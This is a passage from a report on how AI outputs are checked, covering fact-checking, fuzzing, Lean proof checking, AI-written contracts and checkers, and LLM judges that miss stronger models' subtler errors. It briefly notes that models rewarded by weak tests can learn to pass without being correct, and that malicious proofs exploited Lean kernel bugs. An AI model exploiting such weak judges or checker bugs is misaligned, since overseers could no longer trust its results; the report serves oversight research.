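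Researchers have tried to measure omissions too. SAFE's developers combined its verdicts with a target number of facts, but a text can reach the target with trivia. *Beyond Precision* (2026) takes facts from reference sources, weights them by importance and checks how many the text includes. This works if the sources contain the missing fact and the model rates it as important. For the company's summary, the model would have to rate the patients who left the trial as more important than the number of hospitals, which takes some understanding of drug trials.

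True claims can also mislead when they are put in the wrong order. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces a test called MontageLie, built from 1,303 summaries of stories and television episodes. A model rewrote each summary with the same events in a different order. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, and she later leaves him and goes out with John. The altered version puts the outing first, so that it appears to have caused the violence.

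The researchers measured how often an evaluator scored the accurate summary above the altered one, where guessing would give 50%. FActScore, using GPT-4o mini, did so 50.5% of the time. The same model did better, but still poorly, at 64.2% when it compared the whole summary with the source. Splitting the summary into claims had removed the only evidence of the flaw, so rechecking the separate claims could not have found it.

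These problems are less serious when a claim is purely arithmetical. *SoK* cites a system that compares financial claims with official filings and uses a logic program to check the calculations. The system accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92.

A pipeline can also approve a false claim because its source is wrong. Huang and colleagues found incorrect statements even on the websites of respected medical institutions. The same could happen with the company's summary if the pipeline checked it against the published trial report instead of the raw records. If the report had wrongly assumed that the patients who left were like those who stayed, the pipeline would approve every conclusion drawn from that assumption.

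Some claims have no source that settles them. PerplexityAI wrote that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. No page contradicted this, and the annotators rejected it only because neither Faye's Wikipedia page nor the film's mentioned the other. Checking other claims requires an inference that no single passage contains. For example, a checker may have to compare the claim that adults can take 400 mg of ibuprofen with a dose per kilogram of body weight, which requires a calculation and an assumption about the patient's weight.

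An evaluator that treats missing evidence as a sign of error can catch more errors, but it can also flag more correct claims. When Huang and colleagues tried this, the share of medical errors caught rose from 25.6% to 41.9%, but precision fell from 56.4% to 46.8%. The trade-off is likely to be worse for original research, where the most important claims are often true but absent from earlier sources.

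## Running very many tests and checking every proof step

Automated testing tools and proof checkers have far more breadth than any human reviewer or AI model, but almost no understanding of the work. A testing tool can run a program billions of times without information about its purpose. A proof checker can verify every step of a proof that nobody has read. Neither needs to consult sources, so both can check original research, which fact-checkers struggle to do.

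### Millions of generated inputs

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes and similar failures. *Following Dragons* (Luu, Pasdar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the most successful fuzzers work. To test a video player, a fuzzer starts with a few ordinary video files. It changes some bytes in one of them, runs the player on the result and records which branches of the code were used. If the player followed a new path through the code, the fuzzer keeps the altered file and makes further changes to it. It does this thousands of times a second and gradually reaches more of the code, without being told how video files are structured.

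A fuzzer can get stuck at a condition that very few inputs satisfy. Suppose some code runs only when four bytes of the input file have one exact value. There are about 4.3 billion possible values, so a fuzzer that guessed at random 5,000 times a second would need about ten days on average to get past this check.

New bugs also become much harder to find as testing goes on. *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) studied this in almost 300 open-source programs. Twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time, but finding linearly more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines.

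Suppose a program has ten bugs that each appear in about one test in 1,000, ten that each appear in one in 10,000, ten that each appear in one in 100,000, and so on. Several thousand tests will find nearly all of the most common ten. After that, each further group of ten takes about ten times as many tests as the last. Repeated passes by an AI reviewer find new errors more and more slowly for the same reason.

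### Combinations of settings

Some faults appear only when two or more settings have particular values. Combinatorial testing looks for these by trying every combination of a few settings at a time. Suppose a program for analysing drug trials has three on/off settings. Testing every combination of all three takes eight tests, but four are enough to try every combination of any two:

| Test | Include patients who left | Adjust for age | Use a logarithmic scale |
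|---|---|---|---|
| A | Off | Off | Off |
| B | Off | On | On |
| C | On | Off | On |
| D | On | On | Off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of on and off, so a fault that depends on two settings will occur in at least one test, but a fault that needs all three settings to be on will not. The number of tests avoided grows quickly with the number of settings. Ten on/off settings have 1,024 combinations, but 13 tests can include every combination of any three settings.

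How much this shortcut misses depends on how many settings interact in real faults. In 2004, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, two of them at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published figures based on fault reports from four kinds of software. The table gives the share of faults that a given number of conditions was enough to trigger:

| Software | One condition | Two or fewer | Three or fewer | Four or fewer |
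|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% |

No fault in these records needed more than six conditions. But the records include only faults that someone had noticed, so they may make faults look simpler than they are. A fault that needs eight conditions could stay hidden for decades. The tester also has to choose which values to combine. If a fault appears only when a setting is exactly 9,690, no set of combinations will expose it unless the tester included that value.

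### Telling a wrong result from a right one

A test is useful only if there is a way to tell whether the result is wrong. Software testers call this an oracle, and the difficulty of getting one the oracle problem. The easiest oracle is a crash, because a correct program shouldn't crash on any input. The tool Carlini and colleagues used to detect memory errors had given them no false alarms at the time of writing.

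If the trial's analysis program had the wrong sign from page 71 of the drug trial report, and so subtracted the correction instead of adding it, it would still run without crashing and return a plausible number for every set of data. A tester could run it a billion times and not find the error without some idea of what the number should be.

One way around the problem is to check a property that every correct answer must have. For example, listing the patients in a different order shouldn't change the result. This check catches some faults but not the wrong sign, which gives the same wrong answer in any order. A better approach, which would catch the wrong sign, is to invent a trial in which the drug has a known effect and see whether the program recovers it.

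An invented trial could expose the false assumption about dropouts if its invented patients leave because the drug makes them ill. But a tester would build that into the data only after suspecting that the reason for leaving matters. Running the test a million times can't replace the depth of thought needed to design one that catches the flaw.

### When fast random tests beat slow careful ones

Choosing between random and systematic software testing is like choosing between a cheap model and an expert. Random testing picks inputs quickly without analysing the program, while systematic testing takes time to analyse it first so that each test examines something new. In *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, Böhme and Paul worked out when that analysis is worth the extra time.

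Their model divides a program's possible inputs into groups. The program is either right on every input in a group or wrong on all of them, so one test checks the whole group. The model also assumes a perfect oracle. A random test takes one unit of time and may land in a group that an earlier test has already checked. A systematic test takes c units and always checks a new group. The goal is to show that the program works correctly on a given share, x, of its inputs.

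Suppose a random test takes 10 milliseconds and the goal is to cover 90% of inputs. Böhme and Paul calculate that if a systematic test takes longer than 41 milliseconds, random testing can be expected to reach 90% first.

The 41 milliseconds can be derived in a few steps. If there are k groups and the systematic tester takes them in random order, n tests check n/k of the inputs on average, so reaching x takes x × k tests. For the random tester, consider a group that contains a share p of the inputs. The chance that n random tests all miss it is (1 − p)^n, so on average it adds p × (1 − p)^n to the unchecked share. Whatever p is, this amount is never more than about 1/(e × n), where e is roughly 2.718. The unchecked share across all k groups is therefore at most k/(e × n), and it falls to 1 − x after no more than k/(e × (1 − x)) tests. Dividing this by the x × k systematic tests gives the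 cost above which random testing wins:

c = 1 / (e × x × (1 − x))

For x = 0.9 this is 4.09, which corresponds to 41 milliseconds per systematic test if a random test takes 10. With 1,000 groups, the systematic tester needs 900 tests and the random tester needs at most about 3,680, so both take about 37 seconds.

The number of groups cancels out, so the limit on c is the same for a large program as for a small one. But analysing a large program usually takes longer. Böhme and Paul conclude that for every systematic technique, there is a program large enough for random testing to be more efficient. In a longer paper, *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (2015), they also consider a tester who wants to find as many errors as possible in a fixed time. Again, random testing does better on average once c exceeds a certain limit.

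A stricter goal favours the systematic tester. To check 99% of inputs, a systematic test can take up to 372 milliseconds and still keep up. Success in the model is the share of inputs checked, so a fault that affects one input in a trillion hardly counts. That is reasonable for a fault that users run into by accident, but an attacker can choose the one input that triggers it.

### Five million runs of one line

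Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg that had gone unnoticed for 16 years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. The announcement doesn't explain how Anthropic counted the runs, but the technical description by Carlini and colleagues shows why so many could miss the flaw.

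FFmpeg divides each video frame into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice each part belongs to. It reserves one number in the table to mean "no slice". Ordinary video has a handful of slices per frame, so the numbering never gets near the reserved value. But in a frame with tens of thousands of slices, one slice would have the reserved number. FFmpeg would then treat an empty position as part of the picture and write to the wrong place in memory.

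A test exposes a fault only if it reaches the faulty code, puts the program into a state where the fault matters, and produces a failure that someone or something detects. The tools reached the line every time, and they could probably have detected a failure, since this one crashes the program. But apparently no run had enough slices. If each run had at least a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the flaw, the probability that five million independent runs would all miss it is less than 1%. The chance per run was therefore almost certainly much lower, or the runs were too similar to count as independent.

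Testers often judge a suite of tests by the share of lines it runs. That measure would have shown the line in FFmpeg as covered five million times. A reader who compared the range of the slice counter with the range of the numbers in the table could have suspected the flaw without running anything. Mythos found this flaw and several others in FFmpeg in several hundred runs, for roughly $10,000. Carlini and colleagues see a "qualitative difference" between advanced language models and earlier methods, and this case supports them, because more tests of the same kind would probably not have helped.

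Luu and colleagues describe a similar bug in PHP, a programming language used by millions of websites. Fuzzers had tested PHP continuously for several years. PHP's standard tests even included two unusual values for the setting that caused the bug, and both ran the relevant code. But PHP crashed only with certain other values, which were malformed or unusually small and still passed its validity check. Those values don't lead to any new path through the code, so a fuzzer that keeps only inputs that take new paths has nothing to guide it towards them.

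The researchers found the bug by using a discussion among PHP's developers, who had considered during code review whether the code was safe in the situation that this setting controls. The researchers' system, EyeQ, looks for such discussions and adds notes to the code that make the fuzzer keep varying the values in question. A small amount of human analysis of what to vary made the fuzzer much more useful. When a human analyst wrote the notes, the fuzzer found 41 previously unknown bugs in PHP, and the project found 46 in all.

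### Larger test suites for AI-written code

Benchmarks of AI-written code usually judge a program by a suite of tests, each with an input and the correct output. If the suite is small, many faulty programs pass. The well-known HumanEval benchmark averages 7.7 tests per problem. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites EvalPlus, an expanded benchmark in which 80 times as many tests revealed faults that the smaller suite had missed and lowered the pass rate by 15%.

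Ma and colleagues also took AI-written programs that had passed the tests of another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming practice site with its own private tests. LeetCode found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of the solutions to hard ones.

Adding more tests of the same kind brings smaller and smaller gains. The researchers collected 1,840 programming problems with an average of about 37 incorrect human submissions each, then generated random tests for them. The share of incorrect programs caught rose at first and then levelled off below 100%. They attribute this to correlation between tests, and estimate the ceiling as

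1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ)

where p is the average chance that one test exposes an error and ρ is the correlation between tests. If both are 0.1, the ceiling is 65%. However, this formula uses the effective number of looks to calculate the chance of at least one catch, which Bay and Yearick warn against. The gains did slow down over the range that Ma and colleagues tested, but a much longer run might still expose some of the remaining errors.

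The kind of test matters as well as the number. Ma and colleagues found that mistakes in AI-written programs tend to resemble one another, while human mistakes vary much more. Test suites built mainly from AI-generated material caught many of the AI mistakes but missed a large share of the human ones. When models wrote 50 complete tests per problem themselves, the suites often caught less than 60% of the incorrect programs. AI-written programs also did better on these tests than on official ones, which suggests that the models writing the programs and the models writing the tests had some of the same misunderstandings.

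To get more varied tests, the researchers built SAGA, a system that gives a model both correct and incorrect human-written programs to study. Its tests caught 90.6% of the incorrect programs. But they caught every known incorrect program for only 32.6% of the problems, because each problem had dozens of incorrect programs and missing even one counted as a failure. These gaps are especially concerning when developers use tests to reward a model during training, because the model can then learn to write programs that pass without being correct.

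### How a proof checker works

Tests can try only some of the possible cases, whereas a proof can cover all of them. For example, the sum of the first n odd numbers is always n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. Testing this for every n up to a billion would leave infinitely many cases unchecked. A proof needs only two steps. First, the claim is true for n = 1. Second, if the first n odd numbers add up to n², then adding the next one, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1, which is (n + 1)².

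Lean is a programming language in which people can write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. If someone proving that the first n odd numbers add up to n² wrote the next odd number as 2n − 1, Lean would reject the proof, because n² + 2n − 1 is not (n + 1)². Lean can do this without information about why the result matters or how anyone thought of the proof. Taylor (2026) says in *Lean for the working mathematician* that Lean is the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians. Taylor uses it mainly because of Mathlib, a library of mathematics that people have already verified in Lean.

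Most of the software around Lean helps people write proofs, and an error there usually does little harm because a small program called the kernel must accept the finished proof. People can also export a proof and check it with a separate program (de Moura, *Lean*, 2026). *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) calls the problem this addresses a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally verify every result they rely on.

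A proof's author can be far more capable than its checker. Anthropic used AI to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, reports that the code is 13 million lines long. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need 32,500 hours to read it once. The post also reports that the check ran out of memory on an ordinary machine but succeeded on one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

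For invalid steps in a formal proof, coverage is 100% and p is close to 1. This is the clearest case of an evaluator with no depth catching errors made by something much smarter. Translating a proof into Lean used to take a great deal of expert work, but Taylor reports that AI now makes it practical for mathematicians to verify their own papers.

If someone had written the derivation on page 71 in Lean, Lean would have rejected the wrong sign but accepted the dropout assumption. They would have had to state explicitly in the code that patients who left were like those who stayed, and a human reader might have questioned that. But Lean would have accepted any conclusion that followed from the assumption, because it doesn't check whether assumptions are true of real patients.

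The kernel can have bugs too. Release notes from Lean (2026) on July 22 and from Lean (2026) on July 28 describe two that could let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted. A researcher found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The second could also get a false proof past the tool that Lean recommends for checking untrusted proofs. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* describes an invalid AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, that relied on this second bug. Developers have fixed both. An independently written checker, nanoda, didn't have the July 28 bug, but it had a different one that a malicious proof could exploit at the same time. Two checkers are therefore safer than one against accidental errors, but they give less protection against an author who is looking for bugs in both.

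### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one the author meant. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles without errors. But in Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Nobody could prove this version, so people would notice the mistake. A mistake that made a theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof.

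Checking a theorem's statement can itself be a large job. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. To understand the statement, a reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them for objects that Mathlib doesn't yet include. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of these definitions carefully, and thought the strongest evidence for the statement was that Axiom had proved it. The proof is good evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem false, but not against mistakes that would make it weaker. Still, 5,600 lines is a small fraction of the more than 250,000 that the file containing the statement draws on.

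OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026 and withdrew three of them over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. The three had not been formalised, according to Xena, whereas about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. A complete Lean proof of the faulty argument would have been impossible, so trying to write one should have exposed the error. But the withdrawals don't show that the formalised papers are more reliable overall. All three came from one mistake, and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so the mistake could easily have occurred among those by chance.

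Lean code doesn't always cover a paper's main result either. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code didn't state the main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. As of November 12, nobody had systematically compared the formal statements with the papers, though the post's author had no reason to expect problems.

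### Faulty specifications and faulty checkers

The same difficulty arises when developers use proofs to verify software. Verus is a tool that checks whether a program in the Rust language satisfies a contract, which specifies the allowed inputs and what must be true of the output. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,716 files in which AI models had written the contracts as well as the proofs.

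One program was supposed to return the shortest list in a collection. The AI-written contract required a list of the right length but didn't require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], the contract would allow the answer [9]. Verus accepted the file because the program satisfied the contract.

Wang and colleagues tested the accepted contracts in three ways. They checked whether each contract was empty, for instance because every possible output satisfied it. They tried it on examples of right and wrong outputs. They also used Verus to try to prove that it was logically equivalent to a reference contract, meaning that each implies the other. In the list example, [9] satisfies the AI-written contract but not the reference, so the AI-written contract does not imply the reference.

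Only 42.3% of the accepted files passed all three checks. The other 57.7% weren't all wrong, because Verus can fail to prove that two contracts are equivalent even when they are. The examples give firmer evidence, and the researchers rejected 23.6% of the accepted files based on them. But examples also miss errors, and Verus could prove equivalence for only 63.2% of the files that passed them.

Some of the reference contracts also seemed faulty. The researchers picked out 61 of the 762 for closer review and judged 36 probably defective. When they repaired one, 10 of the 11 AI-written contracts that had failed to match it were equivalent to the repaired version.

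AI models also make mistakes when they write the checking program. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write programs that judge whether a task has been done correctly. The 222 tasks included cancelling a booking and repairing a program. The researchers then ran the models' programs on nearly 5,000 valid and invalid solutions.

Depending on the model that wrote them, the checkers rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of the valid ones. In this report's terms, they had high recall but raised many false alarms. Most of the false alarms the researchers analysed came from checkers that rejected every solution to a task, which makes them useless even though they catch every flaw.

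GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score when all the models used the same harness, wrote a checker that rejected all nine valid solutions to its task, which was to handle a bank customer's request to close a credit card. The checker rejected them because its list of permitted operations left out a harmless look-up that the task allowed. The model had tested the checker on a solution of its own, but that solution left out the same look-up. The test also failed for another reason, and the model submitted the checker without confirming that any correct solution could pass.

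More reasoning barely changed GPT-6 Astra's overall score. Yin and colleagues recommend testing a checker on several different correct solutions, because a model that tests its checker only on its own solution may build the same mistaken assumption into both. Checkers already in use need testing too. The researchers started with 267 tasks from established benchmarks and dropped 45 because the benchmarks' own checkers had faults. In 35 of those 45, the checker marked tests as passed when they had never run.

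## Judging the answers of a stronger model

Explanations can't be tested by running them like code, and few arguments outside mathematics can be checked in a proof checker such as Lean, so developers often ask another AI model to judge this kind of work. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines such a judge as a function that takes the work and some context and returns a verdict. The context usually includes the question and the criteria for a good answer. Developers use these verdicts to compare models, filter training data and reward a model during training.

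A judge may rate one answer from 1 to 5, call it right or wrong, or choose the better of two. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice between two answers as the dominant form. In this form, the judge reads a question and both answers, may write out its reasoning, and then names the better one.

Sometimes the verdict depends on which answer comes first. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that swapping the two answers changed 32% of verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and 14.7% from the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7. Asking in both orders takes little effort and exposes some of the unreliable verdicts.

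### One verdict or one per criterion

A judge can give one overall verdict or a verdict on each item in a checklist. For the drug trial report, the overall question might be whether the analysis is sound. A checklist could include whether the patient numbers agree, whether each equation follows from the one before, and whether the patients who left were like those who stayed. The last item might let even a weak judge catch the dropout assumption, because the judge would not have to come up with the question itself. But someone who understands drug trials has to write that item, and the judge benefits from the author's understanding only for flaws the author thought of.

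There is little direct evidence on whether checklists bring weak judges close to strong ones. A good test would have a weak judge and a strong judge assess the same answers, with and without the checklist. The five-stage reviews at AAAI-26 come fairly close to this test, since dividing the review by criterion raised recall, but they used the same model throughout.

Other results suggest that the choice of judge model still matters a lot. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three leading models judged answers one assertion at a time. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5% of the assertions, GPT-5.4 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41.7%, so the judges differed in strictness even on narrow questions. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared prompts, rating scales and models, and found that the model was the biggest source of disagreement.

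An overall verdict can also be right for the wrong reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, asked eight models from 2024 and 2025 to say whether a solution was flawed and, if so, to identify the flaw. Another AI model compared their explanations with those of experts. The table shows the best model's result on each task. The F1 scores treat correct solutions as the ones to find:

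| Material | Telling correct from flawed (F1) | Identifying the flaw | Comparison for identifying the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult medical questions | 0.937 | 80.4% | 34.4% (one clinician) |
| Graduate-level science questions | 0.799 | 69.1% | 78.5% (o3, shown the correct solution) |
| Questions that apply a theorem | 0.872 | 87.4% | 90.5% (o3, shown the correct solution) |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.970 | 76.8% | 59.6% (human experts) |
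| Such arguments with a true conclusion but faulty reasoning | Not tested | 40.1% | 26.4% (human experts) |

On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but much worse at identifying the flaw. A developer who saw only the verdicts would have missed this difference.

The last row is the hardest because the mistake doesn't show in the conclusion. For example, the conclusion that a program fails might be correct, but the line given as the cause might be wrong. Models and experts both tended to miss such mistakes. The experts also disagreed with one another, so some of these cases may have no clear answer.

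### Stronger models make less obvious mistakes

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of weak judges on strong models' answers. Each of 15 models served as both author and judge, which gave 225 pairings. The models were GPT-4o, whose size is not public, and others with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. The 4,444 problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about short texts. A judge saw a problem and one model's solution, without an answer key, then wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict.

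Wrong answers from stronger models were much harder to detect. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers by the weak Llama-3.1-8B (its recall) but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. To keep the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues used only problems on which every answering model had given at least one wrong answer. The pattern held in all three subjects and for nearly every judge. Most judges accepted most right answers, whichever model wrote them.

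The main reason seems to be that weak models make surface mistakes, such as contradicting themselves from one line to the next. A strong model is more likely to overlook a case near the beginning and then reason correctly from there, so a judge that checks the solution line by line finds nothing wrong. When another AI model sorted the solutions, the share with surface mistakes fell steadily as the models that wrote them became stronger. The local flaws that breadth is best at finding are therefore the first to disappear.

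More passes could make up for the lower recall only if the passes were independent. At 17% recall per pass, six would then catch 67% of the wrong answers, about the same share as one pass caught when a weak model wrote the answers. But a judge that finds a coherent argument convincing once will probably find it convincing again.

Errors in the answer keys may explain part of the drop. If a key is wrong, a strong model is more likely to give the true answer, and a judge that accepts it will seem to have missed a mistake. Such errors are unlikely to account for the whole fall from 68% to 17%. The models are also old now, although the same pattern appeared with a larger, 235-billion-parameter model.

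Strong and weak judges performed more alike as the models writing the answers improved. GPT-4o was clearly better than the small Qwen2.5-7B at filtering out weak models' mistakes, but both judges let most of the strong models' mistakes through. A developer who saw only that the two judges performed similarly might conclude that the cheaper one was good enough.

Filtering helped weak models much more than strong ones. On a set of 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B scored 10.3 percentage points lower than the larger Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o discarded the answers it judged wrong, the difference was 2.5 points. Checking many attempts by a weak model can therefore be a good substitute for using a stronger one.

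Judges that developers have specially trained also do worse on newer models' answers. Singh and colleagues trained judges on answers by models that solved 17% to 26% of a set of hard mathematics problems, then tested them on answers by models that solved 42% to 50%. Accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points, depending on the judge and the training method. Training on the stronger models' answers instead raised accuracy by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The drop in accuracy is much smaller than the one Zhou and colleagues found, perhaps because these judges always chose between one right answer and one wrong answer, so a judge that tends to approve answers couldn't approve both.

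### Problems the judge cannot solve

Judges often work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are judging, which goes wrong when they can't solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues found that when a judge rejected a right answer to a hard problem, its own solution contained a mistake 39.1% of the time. A judge that can't solve a problem therefore rejects right answers as well as missing flaws.

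Overall, models that were better at solving problems were also better at judging answers to them. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so guessing scores 50%. On medium-difficulty problems, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the judge's own ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off at about 65%, even for the best judges. On hard reasoning problems, the judges did worse than guessing.

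On the science questions in the *FindTheFlaws* table, the best judge working alone identified 69.1% of the flaws, while o3 identified 78.5% when it could see the correct solution next to the flawed one. This suggests that part of the difficulty was not knowing the correct solution. A weak judge needs much less depth when people can supply that solution, but they can't do this for problems that only the stronger model has solved.

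Judges can also fail on problems they could probably solve. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models give feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then asked all 14 to judge the feedback. Experts spent about 200 hours labelling the feedback from five models, and labels for a sixth already existed. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the correct comments but rejected less than 25% of the incorrect ones.

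The judges' overall accuracy was still high, because only about 7.5% of the comments were incorrect. The strictest judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rejected 53.5% of the incorrect comments and accepted 83.8% of the correct ones. At these rates, in a batch of 1,000 comments, it would reject 40 of the 75 incorrect ones and wrongly reject about 150 correct ones, for a precision of 21%.

If a judge's leniency were constant, developers could correct for it. Jain and colleagues used human labels for five of the models to estimate each judge's error rates, and then used those rates to estimate how often a sixth model was right. Their estimates were within 1.2 percentage points of the true figures. The method assumes that a judge's error rates stay about the same regardless of which model wrote the answers, but Zhou and colleagues found that they can change a lot.

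Suppose a judge accepts 96% of right answers and rejects 68% of an older model's wrong ones. A new model is right 80% of the time, but its mistakes are subtler and the judge rejects only 17% of them. The judge will approve 93.4% of the new model's answers. A developer who corrects this figure using the judge's error rates on the older model will conclude that the new model is right 96% of the time.

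### How much human labelling a weaker judge can save

People can avoid that mistake by checking some of the new model's answers themselves. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, it can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

The method they analyse combines a few human labels with many verdicts from the judge. Suppose the judge approves 90% of 10,000 answers. People check another 500 and find 80% correct, while the judge approves 90% of the same 500. The judge therefore overestimates accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 80%. More verdicts make the 90% more precise, but the 10-point correction still comes from only 500 human checks.

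How much the judge helps depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. Dorner and colleagues prove that the combined estimate can be worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many human labels as people actually made. They then assume that the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right. Under those conditions ρ² is never more than one half, so the factor is never more than 2. The 500 human labels would be worth at most 1,000, even with a billion verdicts from the judge.

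Counting mistakes shows why the limit is so low. Suppose the model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. A judge no more accurate than the model makes at least 100 mistakes in judging those answers. If it catches 30 of the wrong answers, it misses 70, so it must also raise at least 30 false alarms. However many wrong answers it catches, it raises at least as many false alarms, so its precision can't exceed 50%.

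The most useful judge that fits this description rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones. Its ρ² is 0.44, which makes the human labels as useful as 1.8 times as many without the judge. In general, the factor in this best case is 2b, where b is the share of answers the model gets right, so it approaches 2 only when the model is nearly perfect.

Without the human labels, a weaker judge can even rank models in reverse order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets those 85 right and 10 more. Since there are only two possible answers, the judge agrees with a model when both are right and when both are wrong. It agrees with A on 95 questions and with B on 85, so it gives the worse model the higher score. Real models don't improve this neatly, but a weaker judge can still badly scramble their ranking.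 This happened when Llama 3 70B, which was right on 79% of a well-known test, supplied the answer key for ten leading models.

The theorem doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can check them by multiplying, so the judge can be right far more often than the model. A judge that can run a program or consult a reliable source may have a similar advantage. The proof also covers only methods that are right on average and treat the judge as a black box. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimate, but this still requires some knowledge of those rates for the new model.

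For an evaluator that looks for flaws, the theorem's most important limit is that it is only about estimating a model's average score. The judge that rejects 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones saves less than half of the labels needed to estimate that score. But someone looking for the wrong answers could find them all by reading the 200 rejected answers instead of all 1,000. The theorem doesn't rule out such a judge, though the results of Zhou and colleagues and Jain and colleagues show that real judges are rarely that good.

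In their experiments, Dorner and colleagues rarely found that a judge could replace more than half of the human labels, and then only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

### Adding more weak judges

If one weak judge misses most of a strong model's mistakes, a group of them might catch more. Weaver, a system Saad-Falcon and colleagues proposed in 2025, combines several weak judges to approach the performance of a strong one. This works only if the judges miss different mistakes, and the panel of nine that was worth about two independent votes suggests that they often miss the same ones.

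The problem may be getting worse. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Raw agreement is misleading, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. A fairer measure is how far they go beyond chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

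If the two models agreed on 91% of questions, this would be 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues use a version that also accounts for whether the models chose the same wrong answer and how confident they were. They found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, so stronger judges are more likely to make the same mistakes as one another and as the policy.

They also found that judges favour models like themselves. Nine judges marked many models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. The preference extended to models from other companies. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even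 after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy.

Choosing a judge from another company may still help. Zhou and colleagues cite a study by Lu and colleagues that found such judges particularly effective. Models from different companies can become more alike over time and still differ enough to be useful as judges of each other.

Studies seem to conflict on whether using a group of judges helps. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* reports that groups of three judges based on different models had 37.0% less bias than single judges when rating sentiment and 34.6% less when rating toxicity. Adding the second judge brought the largest improvement. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the middle verdict of three language models never beat the most accurate single judge in its main comparison, although the researchers picked that judge after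 seeing the results, which favours it. They also collected 84 errors that a decision model, a cheaper kind of judge, had made with great confidence. In 82 of them, the middle verdict of the three language models was the same wrong answer.

The studies measure different things. Averaging reduces the effect of leniency, because strict and lenient judges offset each other, but it doesn't correct a mistake that none of the judges notices. The 84 errors are an extreme sample, since the researchers chose the most confident ones, and the human label may have been doubtful in some of them. Still, a second opinion would be most valuable for errors of this kind.

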